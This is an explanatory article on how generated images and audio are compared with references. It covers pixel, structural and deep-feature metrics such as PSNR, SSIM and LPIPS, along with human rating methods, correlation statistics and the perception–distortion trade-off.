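# Comparing generated images and audio with references: perceptual metrics, their agreement with human judgement, and their limits

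## Background: references, distances and human ratings

Reference-based evaluation means comparing a generated image or audio clip with a reference, which is an image, a clip or a set of examples that the output should resemble. A program makes the comparison and returns a number. People in this field call any such program a metric, whether the number measures difference or similarity, and even if it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense.

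Image enlargement, or superresolution, is a simple example. An engineer shrinks a sharp photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then has a neural network enlarge it back to full size. The small version has only one sixteenth of the pixels, so the network must fill in most of the detail. A metric measures how close the enlarged image is to the original, which serves as the reference. The engineer can use the metric to compare two networks over thousands of photographs without asking anyone to look at them.

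Compression works the same way, with the original file as the reference for the decompressed one, and so does any test of whether a model can reconstruct its own input. The choice of reference is less clear for editing. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements on the outputs of 17 algorithms that edit images, combine them, redraw a scene from a new viewpoint or turn a picture into a 3D object. The reference was sometimes the correct result and sometimes only the input image. An input image is an awkward reference for an edit, because a metric that penalises every departure from it also penalises the change the user asked for.

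### Paired, set and reference-free scores

All of these are paired comparisons, in which each output has its own reference. Often no such reference exists. Thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for "a wet street at night", and *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) points out that generative systems in general lack a single correct result. The usual alternative is a set comparison, which scores a collection of outputs against a collection of real examples without matching them one to one. The most common metric for generated music and sound effects, the Fréchet Audio Distance, does this by comparing summary statistics of the two collections. A set comparison can show that a model's output as a whole differs from real recordings, but not which clip is at fault.

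Some scores use no reference. One kind predicts people's ratings from the output alone, and another compares the output with the text prompt. The CLAP score, for example, measures how well a sound matches its description. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition to predict people's ratings of generated audio, lists both the CLAP score and the Fréchet Audio Distance as standard practice. Lerch and colleagues explain why reference-free scoring suits speech better than music. Listeners share a clear expectation of what intelligible speech sounds like, so a program can learn it. In music, distortion may be a fault or something the guitarist intended, and it is hard to tell which without a reference.

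### Encoders, embeddings and cosine distance

The oldest metrics subtract one set of pixels or sound samples from another. Most newer ones begin with an encoder, a trained neural network that turns an image or clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. The metric treats each embedding as a point in space and uses the distance between two points to measure how similar the images or clips are. WavLM, a speech encoder behind one of the baseline systems in the AudioMOS Challenge, produces 768 numbers for each short stretch of sound, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

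Suppose an encoder maps the reference to the embedding (3, 4), candidate P to (4, 3) and candidate Q to (6, 8). The Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the reference is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 to P and √(3² + 4²) = 5 to Q, so P is much closer by this measure.

Cosine distance looks only at direction. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, divides by the lengths of both lists, and subtracts the result from 1:

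cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine distance from the reference is 1 − (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.04 for P. For Q it is 1 − (18 + 32)/(5 × 10) = 0, because (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4). Q is now closer than P, and it gets the same score as an exact copy of the reference. Cosine distance runs from 0 for the same direction, through 1 for lists at right angles, to 2 for opposite directions.

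If every list is first scaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance. The reference becomes (0.6, 0.8) and P becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the squared straight-line distance between them is 0.08 and the cosine distance is 0.04. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, rescale the internal activations of image networks in this way before comparing them. The choice of measure matters when the length of an embedding carries information, such as how strongly a pattern is present. The choice of encoder matters more, because if the encoder gives two visibly different images the same embedding, any distance computed from their embeddings is zero.

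### How people's judgements are collected

A perceptual metric is useful to the extent that its scores match what people see or hear, so testing one requires human judgements. How researchers collect those judgements determines which conclusions they can support.

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, a person looks at a reference and two candidates and says which candidate is closer to the reference. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with image patches of 64 by 64 pixels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People took about three seconds per choice. To check the workers' attention, the test included questions with obvious answers, and about 90% of workers got at least 14 out of 15 right. The argument for the method is that people find it hard to give pairs of images consistent similarity scores, as Wang and colleagues note, but can usually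 say which of two images is closer to a reference.

A forced choice between two candidates gives only their order. People have to choose even when both candidates are dreadful or both are indistinguishable from the reference. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a "can't tell" button and dropping any question where three or more of five people pressed it. People also decide for themselves what matters in a forced choice. One person may judge by colour and another by sharpness, but the data include only which candidate each person chose.

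A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that people can reliably detect. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues showed a patch for one second, left a quarter-second gap, showed a second patch for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Each question has a right answer, so responses depend less on personal opinion about which differences matter, but people still make mistakes. Each participant saw 40 check pairs, 32 of them identical and 8 with heavy noise added, and participants called 70.4% of the check pairs "same". Since 80% were identical, they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. The test measures whether people can see a difference, but it gives little information about how large a visible difference is, since a slightly blurred face and a purple face both come out as "different". Even so, metrics that did well on this test also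 tended to do well on the forced choices, with a correlation of 0.928 across the metrics that Zhang and colleagues tried.

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of people's ratings of one item on a fixed scale, typically from 1 for very bad to 5 for very good. The method comes from telephony, and its standard is the International Telecommunication Union's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996). Listeners usually hear one clip at a time with nothing to compare it with. That makes the test easy to apply to any output, but it measures quality rather than resemblance to a reference, so a clean recording of the wrong sentence can score well.

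An item's mean opinion score (MOS) depends on which other items are in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 speech systems together. They ran new tests with only the better half of the systems, then the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11. No clip from those 11 systems received the lowest rating in the original test, but many did when listeners heard only the 11. One system's score fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale. Listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, because their ratings still leaned towards the top of the scale. The 11-system test also distinguished good systems better, with 25 statistically significant differences among pairs of the 11, compared with 2 in the original data.

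Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser whose published MOS was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They note that the listeners, sentences and set-ups all differed, so the scores are not directly comparable. The same caution applies when comparing a MOS in a results table with one from another study. ITU (2016) lists the minimum information that should accompany a MOS so that readers can interpret it.

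MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", tries to pin the scale down. The procedure, from ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), runs as follows:

1. The listener gets the original recording, openly marked as the reference, along with an unmarked set of versions to grade from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The listener can switch between them at will.
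2. The unmarked set contains the output of every system under test and also the original recording again. This is the hidden reference, and a competent listener should give it close to full marks.
3. The set also contains at least two anchors, deliberately degraded copies. The low anchor keeps only frequencies below 3.5 kHz, roughly the sound of an old telephone line, and the middle anchor keeps those below 7 kHz.
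4. The experimenter discards any listener who grades the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If over a quarter of the listeners grade the middle anchor that high on some item, the filtering probably did little damage to that recording, and nobody loses their place because of it.

Because listeners hear the competing versions side by side, MUSHRA can separate systems that differ slightly from each other but greatly from the original. It suits only intermediate quality, and ITU has a different test for small impairments. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and if most are between 80 and 100 the results may be invalid. The anchors do not make scores comparable across tests. The 2015 standard forbids using additional anchors to rescale results between tests, and Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier work in which MUSHRA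 scores changed with the mix of good and bad samples even though the anchors stayed the same.

A more basic obstacle for generated audio is that MUSHRA requires an original, so it works for a codec or a speech enhancer but not for a song generated from a text prompt. ITU has a separate standard for listening tests without a given reference, for cases where fidelity to one is not what matters.

### Computing agreement

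With forced choices, a metric is usually scored by the share of human choices it matches. Suppose five people compare candidates A and B with a reference, and four choose A as the closer match. A metric scores 0.80 on that question if it gives A the smaller distance, and 0.20 if it gives B the smaller distance. The final score is the average over all questions.

Because people disagree, no metric can score 1.00. The standard of comparison is the human ceiling, the expected agreement between two randomly chosen people. If 80% of people choose A, two random people both choose A with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree with probability 0.68.

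"Ceiling" is a loose name for this, because a metric can exceed it. On the question above, a metric that always picks the majority answer scores 0.80, which is higher than the 0.68 because any single person is sometimes in the minority. Ceilings from different tests also aren't directly comparable, because the tests have different chance levels. Zhang and colleagues report 73.9% for their two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues report 67.5% for picking the odd one out of three images, where guessing gives 33.3%. A metric with 60% agreement would be ten points above chance on the two-way test and nearly 27 points above it on the three-way test.

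Small panels make the ceiling too high. If four of five voters choose A, that does not show that 80% of all people would. Six of the ten pairs of voters agree, which gives 0.60, but the squared formula gives 0.68 because it also pairs each voter with themselves. Zhang and colleagues collected five votes per question and describe the squared formula. If they applied it directly to those votes, the agreement between two different people on their data is nearer 67% than 73.9%, and a metric scoring in the high sixties agrees with a person about as often as another person would.

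Ratings call for a rank correlation, which measures how well the metric's ordering of items matches the human ordering, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score by its rank and looks at the differences d between the two ranks of each item:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If a metric ranks five clips as people do, except that it swaps the top two, two clips are each off by one rank. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of clips. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is not, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Because the two coefficients differ for the same mistake, a Spearman figure from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

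Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, so it ignores scale. For this reason *WTMOS* (2026), which predicts MOS from audio, also uses Pearson's correlation, a measure of how nearly the predictions and ratings fall on a straight line. Both coefficients would still be perfect for a program that predicted every MOS exactly one point too high. *Robust Generative Audio Quality Assessment* (2026) adds the mean squared error, which would include that error.

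The correlation between a metric and human ratings depends heavily on whether it is measured at the item or system level. An item-level correlation is computed over individual images or clips. A system-level correlation first averages the human ratings and the metric scores for each generator, then correlates the averages. The example below has three generators with two clips each.

| Generator | People's ratings of its two clips | Metric's scores for the same clips | Averages (people, metric) |
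|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The metric agrees perfectly with human ratings at system level, with a coefficient of 1. At item level Spearman's coefficient is −0.26, and within every generator the metric gives the better score to the clip that people like less. Somebody could therefore use it to choose between generators, but it would do worse than chance at picking the better of two clips.

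Huang and colleagues made system-level Spearman correlation the main measure of their competition because people who evaluate audio generators mostly want to know how the generators rank. The measure is sensible for that purpose, but it gives flattering figures. One team reached 0.965 for the musical quality of 30 systems.

Cooper and Yamagishi's data show how much of the gap comes from people themselves. They correlated listeners' ratings of the top 11 systems in their new tests with listeners' ratings of the same systems in the original test. For the new test with the better half of the systems, Spearman's coefficient was 0.83 at system level and 0.52 at item level. The two panels agreed only moderately about single clips, so it would be unreasonable to expect much more of a metric. For the test with the 11 systems alone, the coefficients fell to 0.31 and 0.16. Rankings become unstable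 when items are close in quality. A high correlation on a mixture of old and new systems therefore shows that a metric can tell bad systems from good ones, which is easier than ranking the best systems against each other.

### Similar in what respect

These procedures all assume that "how similar are they?" has an answer. Psychologists doubted this well before anyone generated images. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) began with the three conditions that a mathematical distance must meet. An object's distance from itself is zero and no distance is smaller, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. He argued that human similarity judgements cast doubt on all three.

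Tversky's best evidence concerns the second condition, symmetry. He gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and asked them to rate how similar the first country was to the second on a 20-point scale. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first: North Korea was rated more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Ratings of geometric figures showed the same kind of asymmetry. So did a task in which people identified block letters flashed on a screen instead of rating similarity. They mistook a letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard had all of the letter's strokes and more (for example, when F was shown and E was the standard), and 12.4% of the time when the letter had all of the standard's strokes and more.

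Tversky's explanation treats each object as a set of features. Similarity goes up with the features the two objects share and down with the features only one of them has:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When asked "how similar is a to b?", people focus on a, so a's private features, those b lacks, count for more (α > β). Most people see more private features in China than in North Korea, so the similarity score is lower when China comes first.

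Cosine distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce asymmetric similarity judgements. How much that matters for generated media is debatable. The reference always plays the same role in a paired comparison, so an asymmetry would affect every candidate in a similar way, and Tversky thought symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. Cosine distance does violate the triangle inequality. The distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.29, and so is the distance from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1. Human similarity judgements can violate it too. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not alike at all.

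Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took up a harsher objection from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He argued that any two things share endlessly many properties, so "a is similar to b" means nothing until somebody says in what respect. Medin and colleagues agreed that the respect matters and that it can change, and they described an experiment by Tversky. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% of people chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary, because Poland had made people think of Cold War politics and Norway made them think of geography.

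A metric that scores each candidate separately against the reference cannot reproduce that reversal, since Sweden's distance from Austria is the same whichever third country is on the list. Medin and colleagues argued that similarity is still not arbitrary, because the act of comparing fixes, in systematic ways, the respects in which people judge things, and that this is why people agree as much as they do. Researchers who build test sets can also narrow these respects in advance. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly so that the subject of the picture would not sway people, while Wang and colleagues named the aspect to compare, such as colour or pose, in the question.

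## Pixel and structure measures for pairs of images

The oldest metrics for paired images compare each pixel value only with the value at the same position in the other image.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pixels, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of pixel i in the reference and the output. In an 8-bit image these values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

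PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the size of the value range, which is 255 for 8-bit images. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that PSNR gives no more information than MSE unless the images have different ranges. Researchers partly choose the range for medical scans, and *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, cites evidence that PSNR depends strongly on how they normalise the intensities.

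Suppose every pixel of copy A is 5 levels too bright, while copy B matches the reference except for a scattered 1% of pixels that are 50 levels too bright. Both have an MSE of 25 (5² for A and 0.01 × 50² for B), and therefore the same PSNR, 10 log₁₀(65,025/25) = 34.15 dB. Few people would notice anything wrong with A unless they saw it next to the reference, but B has visible specks across the whole image.

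The tie arises because MSE ignores where the errors are and how they relate to each other. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves it unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of any error. Wang and Bovik added a constant to every pixel of a photograph, then added the same constant with random signs. The MSE was 400 both times, but the first result looked slightly brighter and the second was badly degraded. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) gives a pair with equal PSNR in which people rated a brightened image 4.4 out of 5 and a blurred one 1.2.

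### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*. They argued that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of objects, which stays the same when the lighting changes, so a metric should separate structure from brightness and contrast. SSIM compares small windows at the same place in both images. For each window it needs the mean brightness μ, the standard deviation σ (a measure of contrast) and the covariance σxy, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. It multiplies three terms:

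- luminance: l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. For 8-bit images, C₁ is 6.5 and C₂ is 58.5. Setting C₃ to half of C₂ simplifies c × s to (2σxy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂). The standard window is 11 by 11 pixels, weighted most heavily in the middle. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions. Identical images score 1, and a window compared with its own negative can score close to −1.

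In copy A, adding 5 to every pixel changes neither the contrast nor the covariance, so c and s are exactly 1. Where the reference has a mean brightness of 100, the luminance term is (2 × 100 × 105 + 6.5) / (100² + 105² + 6.5) = 0.9988. In copy B, a single bad pixel at the centre of a window on flat mid-grey has about 7% of the weight, so it raises the variance from 0 to about 164 while the covariance stays at 0, and SSIM falls to 58.5 / (164 + 58.5) = 0.26. If the bad pixels form a regular grid on a flat grey image, the average SSIM is about 0.81. In a busy patch with a variance of 1,000, the same bad pixel would lower SSIM only to about 0.93, and people also find specks harder to see against texture. On Wang and Bovik's two photographs with an MSE of 400, SSIM was 0.982 for the constant shift and 0.403 for the random signs.

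SSIM's treatment of brightness is more doubtful. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) shows that the luminance term depends almost entirely on the relative change in brightness. This is in line with Weber's law, which holds that the smallest visible change is proportional to the background level. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) objects that Weber's law describes a spot against its background within one image and does not apply to a comparison between two images. SSIM can also give low scores to dark images that look the same, such as a black image and one at level 2, which score only 0.62. Copy A would score 0.21 in black regions. The usual implementation also converts images to greyscale first, so two visibly different colours with the same grey value can score about 0.99.

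### MS-SSIM, FSIM and VSI

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) computes the contrast and structure terms at five scales, smoothing and shrinking both images between scales, so it compares coarse shapes as well as fine detail. FSIM, the feature similarity index, replaces the window statistics with two maps. One marks edges and lines regardless of their contrast, and the other records how steeply brightness changes at each point. VSI adds a map of visual saliency, which is how likely each part of the image is to draw the eye.

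Two recent papers tested all of these metrics. In *PSIM*, Eimon and Kalva scored them on the forced choices that Zhang and colleagues collected, for which the human ceiling is 73.9%. In *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected mean opinion scores for 14,000 enlarged images. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, produced 10,000 of these images, and other networks produced the remaining 4,000.

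| Metric | Forced choices matched | Spearman's ρ, non-diffusion enlargements | Spearman's ρ, diffusion enlargements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 62.9% | 0.630 | 0.257 |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 0.597 | 0.271 |
| MS-SSIM | 61.3% | 0.725 | 0.308 |
| FSIM | 63.8% (colour version) | 0.758 | 0.386 |
| VSI | 64.6% | 0.765 | 0.355 |

SSIM does barely better than PSNR on the forced choices and worse on the non-diffusion enlargements. Wang, Bovik and colleagues had found a clear advantage for SSIM, but they tested only 344 images, distorted by only two kinds of compression. *Understanding SSIM* also cites work showing that SSIM without its constants is almost a function of MSE computed in the same windows.

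The drop in the last column may be partly due to how the pictures were rated. Kukuzei and colleagues' raters saw neither the original nor the small input, so they could give a high rating to an attractive picture with invented detail, which would correctly get a low PSNR. This can't explain the whole drop, because the no-reference metric that did best on the older enlargements also fell, from 0.813 to 0.415.

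### Shifts, new textures and blur

All of these formulas assume that the two images line up. If the output is shifted by one pixel across an edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, each pixel along the edge is off by 150. If 5% of the image's pixels have this error, the MSE is 0.05 × 150² = 1,125 and the PSNR is 17.6 dB, far worse than the speckled copy B. Wang and Bovik shifted a portrait of Einstein slightly to the right and got an MSE of 871 and an SSIM of 0.404, although the quality had hardly suffered. A visibly blurred version did better on both measures, with an MSE of 308 and an SSIM of 0.641.

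The worst case for a one-pixel shift is a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. The shift turns it into its own negative, so PSNR is 0 dB and SSIM is −0.996, close to its minimum of −1. On a fine enough screen, both boards look the same plain grey. A changed pose causes the same problem on a larger scale. If a generated person's head is turned a few degrees, pixels of the cheek are compared with pixels of hair or background, and the score is low even if the likeness is good. Comparing two audio waveforms sample by sample has the same problem.

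A variant called CW-SSIM tolerates small shifts and rotations by comparing wavelet coefficients, which describe local patterns of light and dark. It scored the shifted Einstein image 0.933 and the blurred one 0.603. This tolerance isn't always welcome. *Understanding SSIM* notes that game designers usually want the geometry exactly where they put it.

Pixel and structure metrics can score a blurred texture above a realistic one even when the images are aligned. Suppose a patch of grass has a brightness variance of 400. One model paints the patch a flat average green, and another paints sharp grass with the same mean and variance but different blades. The flat patch differs from the original only by the original's own variation, so its MSE is 400. The new grass adds its own variation, which raises its MSE to 800 and makes its PSNR 3 dB lower. SSIM also ranks the flat patch higher, at 0.13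 against 0.07, because neither patch has any covariance with the original and the new grass has the larger variance. This effect is the main reason these metrics penalize blur too little. *M3-Score* cites a finding that PSNR and SSIM both underestimate blur in medical imaging too.

### The perception–distortion trade-off

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that there is a limit to how far a better paired metric can avoid rewarding blur. They considered tasks such as superresolution and denoising, in which an algorithm must restore an image from a damaged copy that does not fully determine the original. They distinguished the distortion of the results from their perceptual quality.

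Distortion is a paired comparison, the average difference between restored images and their originals under any paired metric Δ. Perceptual quality is a set comparison, how closely the restored images as a group follow the statistics of natural images, regardless of the individual originals. If an ideal judge sees one image that is equally likely to be natural or restored, the probability of identifying it correctly is ½ + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of natural and restored images, so at d = 0 the judge can only guess.

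Blau and Michaeli then defined the best realism that any algorithm can reach without exceeding an average distortion D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Let X be the original image, X̂ the restored image, and p_X and p_X̂ their distributions. P(D) is the smallest divergence d(p_X, p_X̂) that a restoration algorithm can reach while keeping its average distortion Δ(X, X̂) at or below D. "The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" (Blau and Michaeli, 2018) proves that P(D) never rises as D increases, whichever Δ one picks, because a looser limit on distortion only adds algorithms to choose from. For most common choices of d the curve is also convex, so an algorithm already close to the lowest possible distortion has to give up a lot of realism for each small further reduction in distortion.

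Their other theorems matter more because they concern the algorithm with the lowest distortion. If there is only one such algorithm, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of images is enough to make its outputs depart from the statistics of natural images. If several algorithms tie, the outputs of at least one depart from those statistics. A metric can therefore favour realistic outputs on one task, but none does so dependably across tasks.

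Squared error favours blurry restorations. Suppose the damaged copy leaves it uncertain whether a pixel was 0 or 200, with equal odds. An algorithm that outputs 100 is always off by 100, so its MSE is 10,000. An algorithm that picks 0 or 200 at random is right half the time and off by 200 otherwise, so its expected MSE is 20,000. The first algorithm scores better, although the original pixel cannot have been 100. Over a whole image, the lowest expected MSE comes from averaging all plausible originals, weighted by their likelihood, and an average of sharp pictures with edges in slightly different places is blurry.

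Like averaging, choosing the most likely original can fail. Blau and Michaeli tested this rule on noisy handwritten digits mixed with some blank squares. Each output was a valid image, but more of them were blank as the noise increased.

They also bounded how much realism must increase MSE. An algorithm that picks one plausible original at random, in proportion to its likelihood, produces images with exactly the right statistics. Its MSE is twice the minimum, because the true original and the random pick vary independently around the same average. Perfect realism therefore never requires more than twice the lowest possible MSE, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. When a sharp model's PSNR is 3 dB below a blurry one's, sharpness may explain the gap. A much larger gap points to errors that realism doesn't require.

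Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 superresolution algorithms by distortion and realism. With each of six distortion metrics, no algorithm did well on both, and among the best algorithms, those with lower distortion produced less realistic images. They measured realism with NIQE, a no-reference metric. In Kukuzei and colleagues' data, NIQE correlates only weakly with human ratings of images enlarged by non-diffusion methods, and hardly at all with ratings of those enlarged by diffusion methods. This weakens the plot as evidence, but not Blau and Michaeli's theorems, which don't depend on NIQE.

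Compression adds a third quantity, the bit rate, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the resulting three-way trade-off. At low bit rates, the decoder has to fill in more missing detail. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) warns that the output can then look perfectly realistic yet differ substantially from the original, and that PSNR and MS-SSIM become poor indicators of quality.

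How much this should count against PSNR depends on the use. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025), an evaluation of a Google image model on restoration tasks, argues that judging generative models by PSNR and SSIM alone may be unfair and misleading, because these metrics assume a single correct answer and the reference photographs themselves contain noise and blur. The argument is good when any plausible picture will do, but poor for a number plate, where crisp but wrong digits are worse than a smudge and a no-reference metric cannot detect the error. Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a case where accuracy comes first, and recommend reporting both a reference-based metric and a no-reference one.

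### Checking that an output is unchanged

Most of these objections no longer apply when only one output is right. A codec should return the picture it was given. A quantised model, which stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory, should ideally produce the same images as the full model, and so should a model moved to a new serving stack, the software and hardware that run it. To check this, an engineer fixes the prompt, random seed and settings, generates images before and after the change, and compares them pixel by pixel. MSE suits this comparison because it is zero only when the two images are identical. If rounding changes no pixel by more than one level, the MSE is at most 1 and the PSNR is at least 48.1 dB, so 48.1 dB is a natural first threshold.

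PSNR is also adequate for comparing settings of one codec on one image. Wang, Bovik and colleagues observed that many metrics are consistent when the original image and the type of distortion stay the same, but much less reliable when either varies.

An average can still hide local damage. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, a corrupted square of 50 by 50 pixels, each off by 100, gives an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of 34.15 dB, the same as copies A and B. The check should therefore include the largest error in any pixel or tile, and should run on the colour channels rather than a greyscale version.

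A failed check shows that the output changed, not that it got worse. Diffusion models build an image over many steps, so a rounding difference in an early step can grow into a different picture of equal quality. Judging whether the new pictures are as good as the old ones then requires human raters or a comparison between sets of images.

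## Deep-feature distances for pairs of images

Pixel comparisons work well when only one output is correct. Judging an enlarged photograph or a decompressed image of a face requires a metric that tolerates small shifts but still penalises blur. Deep-feature distances attempt this by comparing a neural network's internal activations for the two images. The network was usually trained for another task, such as identifying the object in a photograph.

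### How LPIPS works

The best-known deep-feature distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, three networks that recognise objects in photographs. Each network passes an image through a series of layers made of many small filters. A filter slides over its input and produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly one pattern occurs at each position. Filters in the first layer respond to simple features like edges and colours, while those in later layers respond to larger, more complicated patterns and produce coarser grids.

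LPIPS turns these activations into a distance in five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At each grid position, collect the activations of all channels into one list and scale the list to length 1.
3. Subtract the list for one image from the list for the other at the same position.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, square the results and add them up.
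5. Average these sums over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕw − ŷˡ₀ₕw) ‖²

Here l is the layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of its grid, ŷˡₕw and ŷˡ₀ₕw are the two images' scaled lists at row h and column w, wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

As an example, a layer might have two channels and two positions, with activations at the first position of (3, 4) for the reference and (4, 3) for the output. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. If both weights are 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second weight is 0.5, it contributes 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the two images have the same activations at the second position, the layer's average is 0.04 with equal weights and 0.025 with unequal ones.

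With all weights set to 1, LPIPS computes twice the cosine distance between the two images' feature vectors at each position, so it ignores how strongly a layer responds.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights to human choices without changing the network itself. There are 1,472 weights for VGG and 1,152 for AlexNet. During fitting, a small extra network received the distances of two candidates from a reference and predicted which candidate people had chosen. Negative weights were not allowed, because a bigger difference in a channel should never make two images count as closer. About half of the AlexNet weights ended at exactly zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer but only 27.7% of those in the fifth.

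### LPIPS against people's choices

To fit and test these weights, Zhang and colleagues collected the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), with 484,000 human judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Some patches have traditional distortions such as noise, blur, small shifts and JPEG compression, often two in a row. Others have artefacts from 96 small networks that the team trained briefly. A third group comes from real algorithms that enlarge images, colour greyscale photographs, sharpen blurred video or generate frames between existing ones. The team fitted the weights on the first two groups only and kept the third for testing.

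The table gives the percentage of human choices that each metric matched. The last column averages six test sets, two with artificial distortions and four with the outputs of real algorithms.

| Metric | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Squared pixel error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network, random filters | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
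| AlexNet, all weights 1 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, fitted weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| VGG, all weights 1 | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| VGG, fitted weights | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| VGG, whole network retrained | 81.4 | 64.0 | 69.8 |

AlexNet beat SSIM by nearly six points overall before it was fitted to human judgements. The network with random filters barely beat pixel error, so training mattered, but the training task mattered less. Networks that learned without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, scored between 67.2% and 68.4%.

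The gains were smaller on the outputs of real algorithms, where people would want to use the metric. Fitted weights added 1.9 points for AlexNet on artificial distortions and 0.3 on real outputs. Retraining the whole network on the human choices brought VGG within about a point of the ceiling on artificial distortions, but the retrained AlexNet did worse on real outputs than AlexNet with no fitting. The retrained network had probably adapted to the particular distortions in the training set, which a model that only reweights a thousand or so channels is less able to do.

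If the small panels also inflate the ceiling for real algorithms, the true ceiling is nearer 62% than 69.5%, and AlexNet, at 65%, has already reached it. Many of these questions were hard to judge, so they do little to distinguish good metrics from one another.

### DISTS and texture

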